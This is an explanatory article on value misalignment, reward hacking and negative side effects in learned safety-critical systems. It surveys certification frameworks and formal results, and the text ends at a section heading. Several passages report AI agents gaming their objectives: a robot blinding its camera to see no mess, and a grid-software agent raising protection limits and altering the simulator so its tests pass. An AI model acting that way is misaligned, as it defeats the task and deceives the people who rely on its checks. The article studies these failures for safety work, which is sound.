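# Value Misalignment and Negative Side Effects in Learned Safety-Critical Systems

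## What misalignment means for a system that must be certified

Value misalignment is a mismatch between a machine-learning system's intended objective and the behaviour that engineers optimise the system for or that it has learned. The intended objective is what the people responsible for the system, and the people it affects, want it to achieve and avoid, whether or not anyone has written it down. A misaligned system can have working sensors and bug-free code, pass every test its developers thought of, and still hurt someone because its training objective left something out. The harm is often a negative side effect, which is damage the system does while carrying out its task to something the objective ignores.

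Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices face a demanding version of the misalignment problem because they usually have to persuade a regulator or another outside body that a product is safe before anyone may use it.

### The vocabulary of safety engineering

A system is safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine give flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators and radiation therapy machines as examples in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and engineers call a system safe when its risk is below a level society tolerates. Even commercial jets carry some risk, though it is close to zero. At the 2022 accident rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in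 a fatal accident. Setting the tolerable level is only partly a technical question. The level differs between a passenger aircraft and the same aircraft in military service, and the National Academies want engineers, companies, regulators and the public to set it together.

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm, and a safety requirement states what the system must do, or must never do, to control a hazard. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study sponsored by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), analyses a hypothetical landing system. (DAL A is the assurance level for functions whose failure would be catastrophic.) Neural networks read camera images, and the autopilot uses their output to steer the aircraft onto the runway's centre line after touchdown.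 One hazard is incorrect steering to the left or right. One safety requirement is that the flight management system must announce a failure when the estimates from three cameras disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

Verification checks that a system meets its requirements, and validation checks that the requirements are the right ones. Holloway's *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019) repeats engineers' informal versions of the two, "you build the system right" and "you specify the right system". *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service conforms to specified requirements. The certifier therefore compares the product with written requirements, and if those requirements omit something people care about, only validation can reveal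 the omission.

In aviation, a product has failed if it does something other than what people intended, Holloway explains, even when the cause is a mistake in recording the intention. Some engineers use the word only for departures from the explicit specification. By aviation's usage, misalignment is already a kind of failure and needs no new category.

### Written rules and learned rules

Programmers write the rules that govern conventional software, whereas a machine learning algorithm derives them from data. An engineer can usually point to the lines of code in a conventional flight computer that carry out a given requirement, but a neural network has no such lines, only millions or billions of numerical parameters.

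Training sets those parameters. In supervised learning, engineers supply examples labelled with the right answer, such as a street photograph labelled "pedestrian". An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model's answers differ more from the labels. In reinforcement learning, there are no labelled answers. The model, or agent, acts in an environment, and a reward function assigns a number to what happens. Training searches for a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that collects as much reward as possible. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats loss and reward as roughly equivalent, except that training minimises loss and maximises reward. Training optimises only the specified objective, which is made up of losses, rewards, labels and constraints.

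The specification of a learned system has to cover its data and training procedure as well as its code, which is why Tambon and colleagues judged most existing standards inapplicable. The FAA (2024) separates "learned AI", which stays fixed once training ends, from "learning AI", which can keep changing in operation. Learned AI is easier to certify because the certifier can examine the same model that will fly.

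Learned models also make mistakes far more often than safety engineers normally accept. The National Academies contrast a 5 per cent error rate, which is excellent on a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with the failure rate below one in a billion required of critical subsystems. These errors are a serious obstacle to certification, but they are a separate problem from misalignment. A model could reproduce its labels perfectly and still be misaligned if the labels were a poor record of what people wanted.

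### From values to behaviour

Rudner and Toner use a robot that carries a mug to illustrate how a designer's intent is translated into behaviour. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to its new place within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification is what the designer writes, perhaps a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises slowness or a wrong destination. The revealed specification is what the robot then does. Even in this simple example, the formula omits the condition of the mug, so a robot that cracked it while setting it down would not be penalised.

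A certified system has one more stage, because engineers write safety requirements before they write an objective. Part of what was intended can be lost when engineers turn values into requirements, when they turn those requirements into an objective, and when the system learns behaviour from that objective.

Requirements begin with stakeholders, whom Holloway defines as people with an interest in what the product does and the authority to influence it. A pedestrian has a strong interest in how a car brakes but no authority over its design, so the pedestrian's wishes enter the requirements only if a safety assessor or regulator adds them. The aviation framework Holloway sets out also assumes that stakeholders know enough to express what they want, and applicants need only state this assumption, not justify it. Holloway argues that aviation has long and successfully inferred competence from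 people's adherence to its rules, and that the working group could turn the assumption into a constraint if it proved wrong. This seems reasonable for a flight control computer, but less so for a machine that takes over a task people have always done by judgement, such as driving, because nobody has ever had to write down everything a considerate driver does.

The top requirement for the runway system is that the perception subsystem shall compute the angle between the aircraft's centre line and the runway's during approach and landing. A requirement one level down assigns that job to the neural network. In ordinary software, the lowest-level requirement would then describe an algorithm. Here the algorithm is learned from the training data, so Paul and colleagues instead required the data to include artificially varied examples that cover every known non-adversarial variation in the input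 that can affect the output. This requirement describes a dataset rather than an aircraft, and any intention that the data and the loss do not encode has no influence on training. A count of classification errors, for example, gives the same weight to mistaking a child for a road sign as to mistaking a bin for a bollard, unless somebody weights them differently. Labels can mislead in the same way. Rudner and Toner recount that Amazon trained a tool for screening job applications on the résumés of people it had already hired, and the tool learned to mark down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

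A system trained on a good objective can still behave badly. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training data does not guarantee correct outputs on new inputs. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a vision model that assigns an 83 per cent probability to a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which a person could hardly tell from the first, it gives the same object a 26 per cent probability of being human and a 67 per cent probability of being a road sign. A policy can also learn a goal that matched the right one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

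### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues, whose paper combines engineering with ethics and law, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. People's intentions are implicit and ambiguous, and no concrete specification contains all of them. Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes, which they illustrate with automated driving in cities.

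One cause is the complexity of the environment. Nobody can list everything that may happen on a city street, and any list would become incomplete as new kinds of vehicle appear and people change their habits around automated cars. Another cause is the complexity of the system. An automated car needs several types of sensor to cover one another's weaknesses, and software to merge their readings and predict what other road users will do. Each addition makes the behaviour of the whole harder to specify. The third cause is the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. Because there is no driver to take over, the specification must define what the car does in every situation, including those with no completely safe option.

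This transfer of judgement affects values most directly. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, observe that the decisions handed over would otherwise depend on human intuition, ethical judgement and other properties that nobody can specify. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, compare two scenes in which a car's sensors detect a similar stretch of free road ahead. On a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, the car may reasonably drive on. In the second scene, lessons have just ended at a school on one side of a street, and a school bus is waiting on the other. Even the speed limit may be too fast there, because children could step out between parked cars. Most drivers would slow down without being able to state the rule they had followed.

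Machine learning can produce functions that no one knows how to write by hand, but Burton and colleagues argue that it does not remove the difficulty of specifying what a system should do. Engineers who skip the specification must later demonstrate that the learned behaviour meets the intent, which requires knowing what the intent was.

Formal proof runs into the same trouble. Rueß and Burton take the case of automated emergency braking. Let *S* be a set of situations already known to be safe, and let *EB* stand for the braking manoeuvre. The safety problem then reduces to proving

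*EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S*,

which means that braking from any situation in *S* always leads to a situation that is also in *S*. The proof may be hard, but it is a well-defined piece of mathematics. Choosing *S* is another matter. If the engineers who drew up *S* forgot the motorcyclist close behind, the theorem is still true and the motorcyclist is still in danger.

Developers mostly respond by limiting what the system has to handle. They confine automated motorway driving to certain roads and weather and forbid overtaking, and they restrict city vehicles to areas for which they have detailed maps and validation data. They also keep machine learning to narrow functions and check its output against other sensors. Burton and colleagues note that the first approach makes the vehicle less useful and the second requires more components. These limits reduce the number of situations a specification must cover,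 but developers still have to determine what people want in the remaining ones.

Rueß and Burton distinguish safety problems that come from the difficulty of the task, and would arise whatever technique the engineers chose, from those that come from the technique, such as a neural network's sensitivity to small changes in its input. An incomplete statement of what people want is a problem of the first kind, because a more accurate network would follow the same incomplete statement more accurately.

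### The Overarching Properties

Aviation has a framework that shows where misalignment sits in a certification argument. It grew out of a workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015, and it offers an alternative to long lists of prescribed development activities. An applicant instead argues that the finished product has three Overarching Properties:

- **Intent.** The written record of what stakeholders want is a correct and complete account of what they do want.
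- **Correctness.** The product does what the record calls for, under all the operating conditions that people can foresee, abnormal ones included.
- **Innocuity.** Anything in the product that the record does not call for has no unacceptable impact. An older name for this property, which Tambon and colleagues use, is acceptability.

A product can have one of these properties without the others. Holloway's example is a product with errors in its requirements, which lacks Intent but may have Correctness and may or may not have Innocuity. Misalignment from an incomplete objective fits this description closely. Suppose engineers require a car to stop before any obstacle and train a policy that always does so, but never mention the traffic behind. The car has Correctness but lacks Intent, because the record leaves out something people want. If it also brakes much harder than it needs to, because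 nothing in training discouraged this, it does something dangerous that the record never called for, so it also lacks Innocuity. Verification against the written requirement would detect neither problem.

The framework locates the problem better than it solves it. It defines an impact as unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment, which is the systematic search for ways the product could cause harm. But its properties do not cover the quality of that assessment. A system can therefore satisfy Innocuity and still cause a harm that the assessors overlooked, just as it can satisfy Intent and still violate a wish that the stakeholders never voiced. An assessment that missed such a harm could fairly be called unsystematic, but then Innocuity depends entirely on the assessors' foresight.

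Innocuity concerns the parts of a product that no requirement calls for. This makes it harder to apply to neural networks, because engineers cannot always divide a network into parts and trace each one to a requirement. Paul and colleagues instead look for every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable impact, and require either the component or something downstream of it to deal with each. The three cameras serve this purpose. The researchers concede that it is hard to prove such a search complete. Redundancy of this kind is also better suited to scattered errors than to misalignment, because three networks trained towards the same mistaken objective may well agree with one another and so raise no alarm.

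Published trials suggest that the properties reveal different weaknesses. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, summarises a trial in which engineers applied them to a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. The engineers established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative enough. As of July 2026, the FAA and NASA were still considering the properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit.

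### The cleaning robot

Machine learning researchers have classified failures in a similar way. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) define an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sort accidents by where the process went wrong, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as the running example.

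Sometimes the designer writes the wrong objective, so that even perfect learning from unlimited data would lead to harm. One such harm is a negative side effect, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase that is in the way of the quickest route to the mess. The objective covers only cleaning, which in effect gives the vase no value. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also damage walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list every possible kind of damage.

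Reward hacking also starts from a wrong objective, but the system fails at the task itself, whereas the robot that broke the vase still cleaned the floor. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by switching off its camera or covering the mess with something opaque, leaving the office dirty.

Distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, can cause an accident even when the objective is right. For example, methods that a cleaning robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. Amodei and colleagues class this as a fault of the learning process, along with unsafe exploration, such as the robot trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet. They separately class objectives that are right but impractical to consult often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray mobile phones, but it cannot ask the office staff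 about every object it finds.

In aviation's terms, the broken vase is a failure of Intent and, if the damage is serious enough, of Innocuity. The factory accident is a failure of Correctness if someone could have foreseen the robot's use in a factory. Whether reward hacking is also a failure of Correctness depends on which document counts as the record of intended behavior. The robot with its camera off satisfies its reward function but violates a plain requirement that the office be clean. An inspector with that requirement would catch the failure by checking for dirt, including under the rug, but would have no reason to check the vase, because the requirement covers only cleanliness. None of these accidents requires someone to deliberately make the model fail, as an adversarial attack does.

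## Theory: why an incomplete objective leads to harm

A robot can do harm without any fault in its training. Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. It earns a reward of 100 for each delivery and loses 1 for every second the trip takes. Route A takes 20 seconds, but on one trip in ten the robot stops where it blocks an emergency exit. Route B takes 21 seconds and never blocks an exit. The hospital counts a blocked exit as a harm of 50 on the same scale, but the engineers left it out of the reward.

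| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 100 | 100 |
| Time | −20 | −21 |
| **Specified objective** | **80** | **79** |
| Expected harm from blocking the exit | −5 | 0 |
| **Intended objective** | **75** | **79** |

A well-trained robot takes route A because it scores one point more, which leaves the hospital four points worse off on average. Let *H* be the harm of a blocked exit. The true value of route A is 80 − 0.1*H*, so route B is better whenever *H* is more than 10. But the reward does not include *H*, so *H* cannot affect the robot's choice. If a blocked exit did 5,000 points of harm, route A would be worth −420, and the robot would still take it because it is one second faster.

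Better training would not help. A robot that picked its route at random would score an average of 77 on the intended objective, two points more than the perfectly trained robot.

The omission matters only because the quicker route is also the more harmful one. If route B took 19 seconds, the robot would avoid the exit anyway, and no test of its behaviour would reveal that the reward was incomplete. Building work that added two seconds to route B would then send the robot past the exit.

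### When the losses have no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad such losses can become when a robot can keep trading one thing people value for another. It describes the state of the world, *s*, by *L* numbers called attributes, each measuring something a person cares about. The person's utility *U* rises with every attribute. The constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. Because *C* also rises with every attribute, the attributes cannot all keep increasing. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

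The robot receives a proxy objective, which stands in for the real one and depends on only some of the attributes. It then changes the world continuously, within the constraint, to increase the proxy, which either reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of them were still above that value. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have converged.

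Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose all four start at 5, for a utility of 20. A system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality will push each of those to about 7.1 and the other two to zero. This sum, the proxy, rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

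The loss is limited here because the floor is zero. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it has no limit. For any level of utility *u*, the theorem concerns the set of feasible states that are at least that good. This set is compact, roughly, if a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than *u*. If the set is compact for every *u*, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or lower, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some *u*, there is an incomplete proxy that a robot can optimise for ever without this guaranteed loss. The theorem covers only continuous proxies that always rise when one of their attributes rises.

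The proof uses the same exchange as before:

1. Among the feasible states with utility of at least *u*, pick the one with the highest proxy value. Compactness guarantees that there is one.
2. From that state, lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. If the floor is low enough, the new state is feasible, and its proxy value is higher.
3. The first state had the highest proxy value of any state with utility of at least *u*. Any state with a higher value must therefore have utility below *u*, and a robot that keeps raising the proxy will eventually reach such a state.

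Compactness usually comes from diminishing returns. The first minute saved on a delivery may be worth a great deal and the tenth very little, but a robot with an incomplete objective will keep saving minutes by sacrificing things its objective leaves out.

A real hospital robot may not meet these assumptions. It has a top speed and a fixed set of corridors, so it soon runs out of exchanges. Once it is travelling the shortest route at full speed, blocking a second exit would not make it any faster. Engineers can also write a reward that stops rising, such as one that gives the same reward for any delivery within a minute. The robot would then have no reason to prefer route A or to avoid it. The theorem also concerns a robot that optimises its proxy to the limit, whereas engineers eventually stop training and usually freeze the policy before certification.

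Physical limits rule out infinite losses, but a regulator is concerned with losses above a tolerable level, and a machine that can block a fire exit or give the wrong dose can exceed that level well within its limits. The exchange argument also applies to finite processes, wherever a robot can gain a little reward by giving up something its objective omits.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the robot to leave every attribute the proxy omits unchanged. If the proxy also values the other attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Impact penalties, which subtract reward when an agent changes its surroundings, are meant to approximate this.

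The other remedy is for people to revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might ruin something valuable for a tiny gain before anyone could react. Revision is more likely to help if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly. People can then build the proxy from the attributes they currently care about most, and change which ones it includes as their priorities shift. Certification makes this harder, because each revised objective may require assessing a new model.

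### Hackable rewards

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on a particular picture of scarce resources. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, do without it and ask when improving a policy by one reward function could make it worse by another. Let *J*₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under the first function, usually with later rewards discounted, and *J*₂(π) the total under the second. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

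*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In other words, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as they do with the robot's two routes through the hospital. The robot still delivers its medicine, so its behavior is not reward hacking in the narrower sense of defeating the purpose of the task. The formal definition also covers side effects because it compares only total rewards.

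Some incomplete rewards are unhackable, meaning that they never rank a worse outcome above a better one. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that omits only the kitchen is unhackable, though it sometimes treats unequal combinations as equal. If the reward omits the bedroom too, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. An omission is harmless if the total value of everything omitted is no greater than the smallest difference the reward counts. The hospital's reward fails this test because it counts a difference of one second, worth 1, but omits an expected harm of 5.

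The main theorem shows how rare harmless omissions are. It applies if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that engineers can adjust at least one policy slightly in any way without leaving the set. Two reward functions can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one gives every policy the same score.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted if rewards are. Its expected reward is a sum of these coordinates, weighted by the reward function. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in this space, and policies further along it score higher. If two reward functions define different directions and every small step from a policy's point is available, some step will raise expected reward under one function and lower it under the other.

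The result still holds even among good policies, meaning all policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance. It also holds for policies that behave almost deterministically.

A finite list of policies is different, because their visit counts are points with gaps between them. Skalse and colleagues start from the true reward and rotate its direction until two policies that used to differ are tied, which gives an incomplete reward that never reverses a pair. Their original theorem stated that such a reward exists for any finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. The hospital robot's two routes fail this condition, because two points always lie on a line. Any reward that distinguishes between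 the routes must put either A or B first, so it either agrees with the intended objective or reverses it. The 2026 paper also proves a similar impossibility result in a theory that covers agents exploiting errors in their model of the world, but that theory has no matching guarantee for finite sets.

A controller that chooses from a short list of approved manoeuvres is closer to the finite case, which is a reason to restrict what a certified system can do. But the theorem shows only that some safe incomplete reward exists. To check whether their own reward is safe, engineers would have to know how the intended objective ranks the policies.

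A reward can also be hackable without being likely to cause harm. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition includes cases of no practical concern. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable because the robot could have solved climate change while scoring poorly on dishes, though training is very unlikely to find such a policy. They suggest that future work should weight each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it. Under the current definition, almost every practical reward is hackable, so a certifier who rejected all hackable rewards would reject nearly everything.

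Adding terms to a reward can also cause misalignment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that must pass through a useful intermediate state to reach its real goal. If the designer rewards the intermediate state one-twentieth as much as the goal, the agent can earn a higher average reward by staying there forever, because reaching the goal commits it to a long time in an ordinary state afterwards. Similarly, a hospital robot rewarded for keeping its battery full might stay at the charger instead of working.

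### The frame problem

The theorems so far assume a complete list of what people value and a specified objective that omits part of it. But it is hard to write down everything an action should leave unchanged. Computer scientists have known this difficulty as the frame problem since *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with two rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden. In classical logic, only its new position follows from the rules, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

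The obvious repair is to add rules such as "moving an object leaves its colour unchanged", one for each property that each action does not affect. These rules are called frame axioms. Most actions affect few properties, so *M* actions and *N* properties require almost *M* × *N* axioms. With 20 actions and 500 properties, that is nearly 10,000.

Logicians wanted to replace all these with one default rule, the common sense law of inertia, under which an action is assumed to leave a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this rule because adding a fact to a classical theory never removes a conclusion. A default conclusion has to be withdrawn when there is an exception, such as when moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour. Researchers developed new logics that allow this, and according to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is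 more or less solved.

*On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses the same difficulty for programmers specifying what a procedure should do. A specification has two parts. The postcondition requires that the requested change happened, and the frame condition requires that nothing else changed. If the hospital robot brings the medicine to the ward but blocks an exit on the way, it meets the postcondition and violates the frame condition. In these terms, a negative side effect is a harmful violation of the frame condition by a system that may well have met its postcondition.

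People still tend to check whether a system did what was asked more carefully than whether it changed anything else. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested the programs that grade AI agents on two sets of everyday and office computing tasks. In one AppWorld task, the agent must ask three colleagues for their share of a restaurant bill. Abrich took a correct solution and repeated its last step, so that one colleague received two requests, and the grading program still accepted it. In WorkArena, the grading program accepted all 36 forms in which Abrich had filled in a field nobody asked for, when it checked them once after submission. All the runs confirmed as wrongly accepted involved unrequested changes, and none were runs in which Abrich had left work out or entered wrong values. Abrich designed the tests after reading the grading code,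 which partly explains this contrast.

A grader that accepts the duplicate request gives it the same reward as the correct solution. Training on that reward would not teach an agent to send duplicates, but it would not correct an agent that already does. The hospital robot's reward is worse, because it gives one extra point for taking the harmful route.

Abrich closed the payment loophole by requiring exactly one new request for each colleague who owed money. This works because a database holds a definite set of records, which a program can compare before and after. A hospital has no such list, and the robot cannot literally satisfy "nothing else changed" there, because it uses up its battery, opens doors and makes a nurse step aside. Somebody has to decide which changes matter. Engineers can list the things the robot must protect, but anything they forget is then unprotected. Listing the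 changes it may make is safer, because any change missing from the list counts as a violation, but this may stop the robot from working.

Logic does not help with that decision. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot that lifts a teacup also moves the spoon in the cup, and it is unclear how the robot could ever know that it had considered every such consequence. Restricting the search to relevant consequences does not solve the problem, because the robot must still work out what is relevant, which depends on the task and the setting. The philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned even the assumption that most things stay the same after an action. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. Explaining why such a silly property does not count requires a view about which properties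 matter.

### How much information a safe objective needs

If nobody can write a complete objective, a fairly detailed one may be enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates a minimum amount of detail. It considers objectives that judge only outcomes, not the actions that led to them, and an agent capable enough to find the best policy for its proxy objective in its environment. It measures detail as the number of bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward.

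Marklund and colleagues define performance as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold *v*, chosen between two reference points. The first is the best result a policy could achieve if its designer knew nothing about the environment or what people want. For instance, a humanoid robot with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result when a capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward. They expect this to be much worse, because the agent would rearrange the world for a purpose unrelated to anyone's wishes.

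Let *w* be slightly above the second reference point (to be exact, its average plus half a standard deviation). Let *p* be the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. Then a proxy that avoids catastrophe must contain at least

(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*w*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *w*))]

bits of information about the true reward. The part in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become harder to pick out from the rest. The factor 1/*p* is there because identifying one safe outcome is not enough. That outcome may be out of reach in the actual environment, so the proxy needs a list of alternatives, and on average the agent must go through about 1/*p* of them before finding one it can bring about.

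Marklund and colleagues apply this to an AI that writes and maintains the software for an electricity grid. An outcome is the whole future record of the system, which could take terabytes to describe, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. They imagine the designers rewarding the agent for fewer power cuts and for passing simulated tests. Most cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading exceeds a limit, so the agent raises the limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could not list every such trick in advance, just as they could not list all the damage a cleaning robot might do.

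For a narrow controller, the same formula gives a very low minimum. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, *w* is 0.1, and the robot can reach a given outcome with probability 0.9. The minimum is then about 0.8 bits, less than the answer to one yes-or-no question. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a controller that meets it can still be unsafe. The hospital robot's reward contains more than one bit about what the hospital wants, and the robot still goes down the wrong corridor because of that reward.

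Other assumptions also fit a certified controller poorly. The basic theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning how bad one blocked exit is would reveal nothing about the next. A second version groups outcomes that have the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum could still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally hard to reach. That is plausible for a grid's entire future, but less so for a robot whose outcomes fall into a few broad groups, such as "exit clear" and "exit blocked".

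Whether a system that has learned nothing is harmless also depends on the machine. A delivery robot can stand still, but an aircraft in flight cannot. In much safety-critical equipment, a system that can't do its task is at least as dangerous as one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

The same paper proves a more hopeful result. However few bits the designers can supply, some proxy, combined with some limit on how hard the agent optimises it, does better than the uninformed policy. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem does not identify the right limit for a particular machine. Marklund and colleagues also leave open what happens when engineers train a system, stop early and freeze it, as they usually do before certification.

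In a later paper they refine the definition of catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, first ask what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and call the answer the baseline value. Anything below it is a loss, but a robot that knocks over a vase has hardly caused a catastrophe. They therefore add an orthogonal value, which is the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. Technically, it is the future that follows the simplest possible probability distribution, independent of what people want. Performance *V* is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

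*V* ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In their main illustration, a player has spent a long time building a city in Minecraft. A future with orthogonal value would be a random jumble of blocks or empty air, so η measures roughly how much of the city the agent has undone. In a simpler grid world, they calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of zero, so an agent that scored 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

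This is a definition, not a prediction that any agent will cause a catastrophe. Its scale is also much larger than the one used in safety engineering. In aviation, the loss of one aircraft is classed as catastrophic, but that loss is very small compared with the undoing of everything people have built. The baseline value is more useful to a certifier, who can use it to compare outcomes with and without the system.

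### Staying close to known behaviour

A certifier often knows a good deal about how an existing system behaves, such as a human driver or an older controller. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, bases its definition of reward hacking on this kind of knowledge. The definition starts with a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking happens if optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. The 2024 definition counts only results worse than the reference policy, and ignores cases where the proxy and the true reward rank policies that nobody would use in opposite orders.

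Even a perfect correlation between the specified and intended rewards in past data does not prevent harm. Suppose the hospital's old robot always took route B and failed to deliver 2 per cent of the time, averaging 77. It never blocked the exit, so the two rewards are identical in all its records. A new robot with the same failure rate, trained on the specified reward, takes route A. The average specified reward rises to 78, but the average intended reward falls to 73.

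Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that takes account of this. They assume that the true reward could be any function with a given correlation *r* to the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. Let *g* be the new policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Let χ² measure how far the new policy's mixture of situations and actions differs from the old one. The improvement in true reward, in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy, is then at least

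*r* × *g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²).

The first term is the gain in the proxy, reduced to account for imperfect correlation. The second is a penalty for departing from familiar behaviour, which falls to zero as the correlation approaches 1. If the total is positive, the new policy really is better than the old one.

The guarantee applies only if everything the new policy does is something the reference policy also did at least sometimes. For the hospital robot, the correlation is 1 and the formula would guarantee a gain of one point, but the reference policy never took route A, so the theorem does not cover the change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward could be arbitrarily bad outside the reference policy's experience.

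Of the 2026 results, this one best fits a narrow certified controller, because its developers often have long records of an accepted system and good reason to stay close to that system's behavior. They would still have to establish the correlation, which is difficult when nobody can write down the true reward. The guarantee also applies to averages, while a regulator may care most about a harm too rare to appear in the records. Liu and colleagues give a version for when the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It shows engineers which features could do the most harm, but they can only include a feature, such as the emergency exit, if they think of it first.

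## Experiments with deliberately faulty objectives

Researchers can prove that a harmful policy scores well on an incomplete objective, but such a proof cannot show that ordinary training will find that policy. To investigate this, they train an agent in a simulator on a proxy objective and score the result with a second objective, usually called the true reward, which represents the intended one.

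### Four simulated tasks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out an early systematic study of deliberately faulty objectives in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Their agents controlled a few automated cars among human drivers, set restrictions during an epidemic, dosed insulin for a patient with diabetes, and played an Atari video game. Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability by changing neural network size, training length, the precision of the available actions and the noise in the observations.

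The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than the weaker ones. Sometimes an agent's behavior changed past a certain level of capability, and its true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues called these changes phase transitions. Such transitions make monitoring difficult because tests of a slightly weaker agent may show no sign of the drop.

Researchers still use these environments. Liu and colleagues used the following versions of three of them:

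| Task | The proxy counts | The true reward counts |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Speed, acceleration, distance between cars | Journey time, acceleration, distance between cars |
| Epidemic | Infections, severity of restrictions, abrupt changes in restrictions | The same three, plus political cost |
| Insulin | The patient's expected costs | Danger from the patient's blood sugar level |

The epidemic proxy omits political cost, which has a weight of 10 in the true reward, the same as infections. The two terms for restrictions have weights of 0.1 and 0.01. The other two proxies replace what people want with something that usually accompanies it.

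### How a traffic controller learned to stop cars

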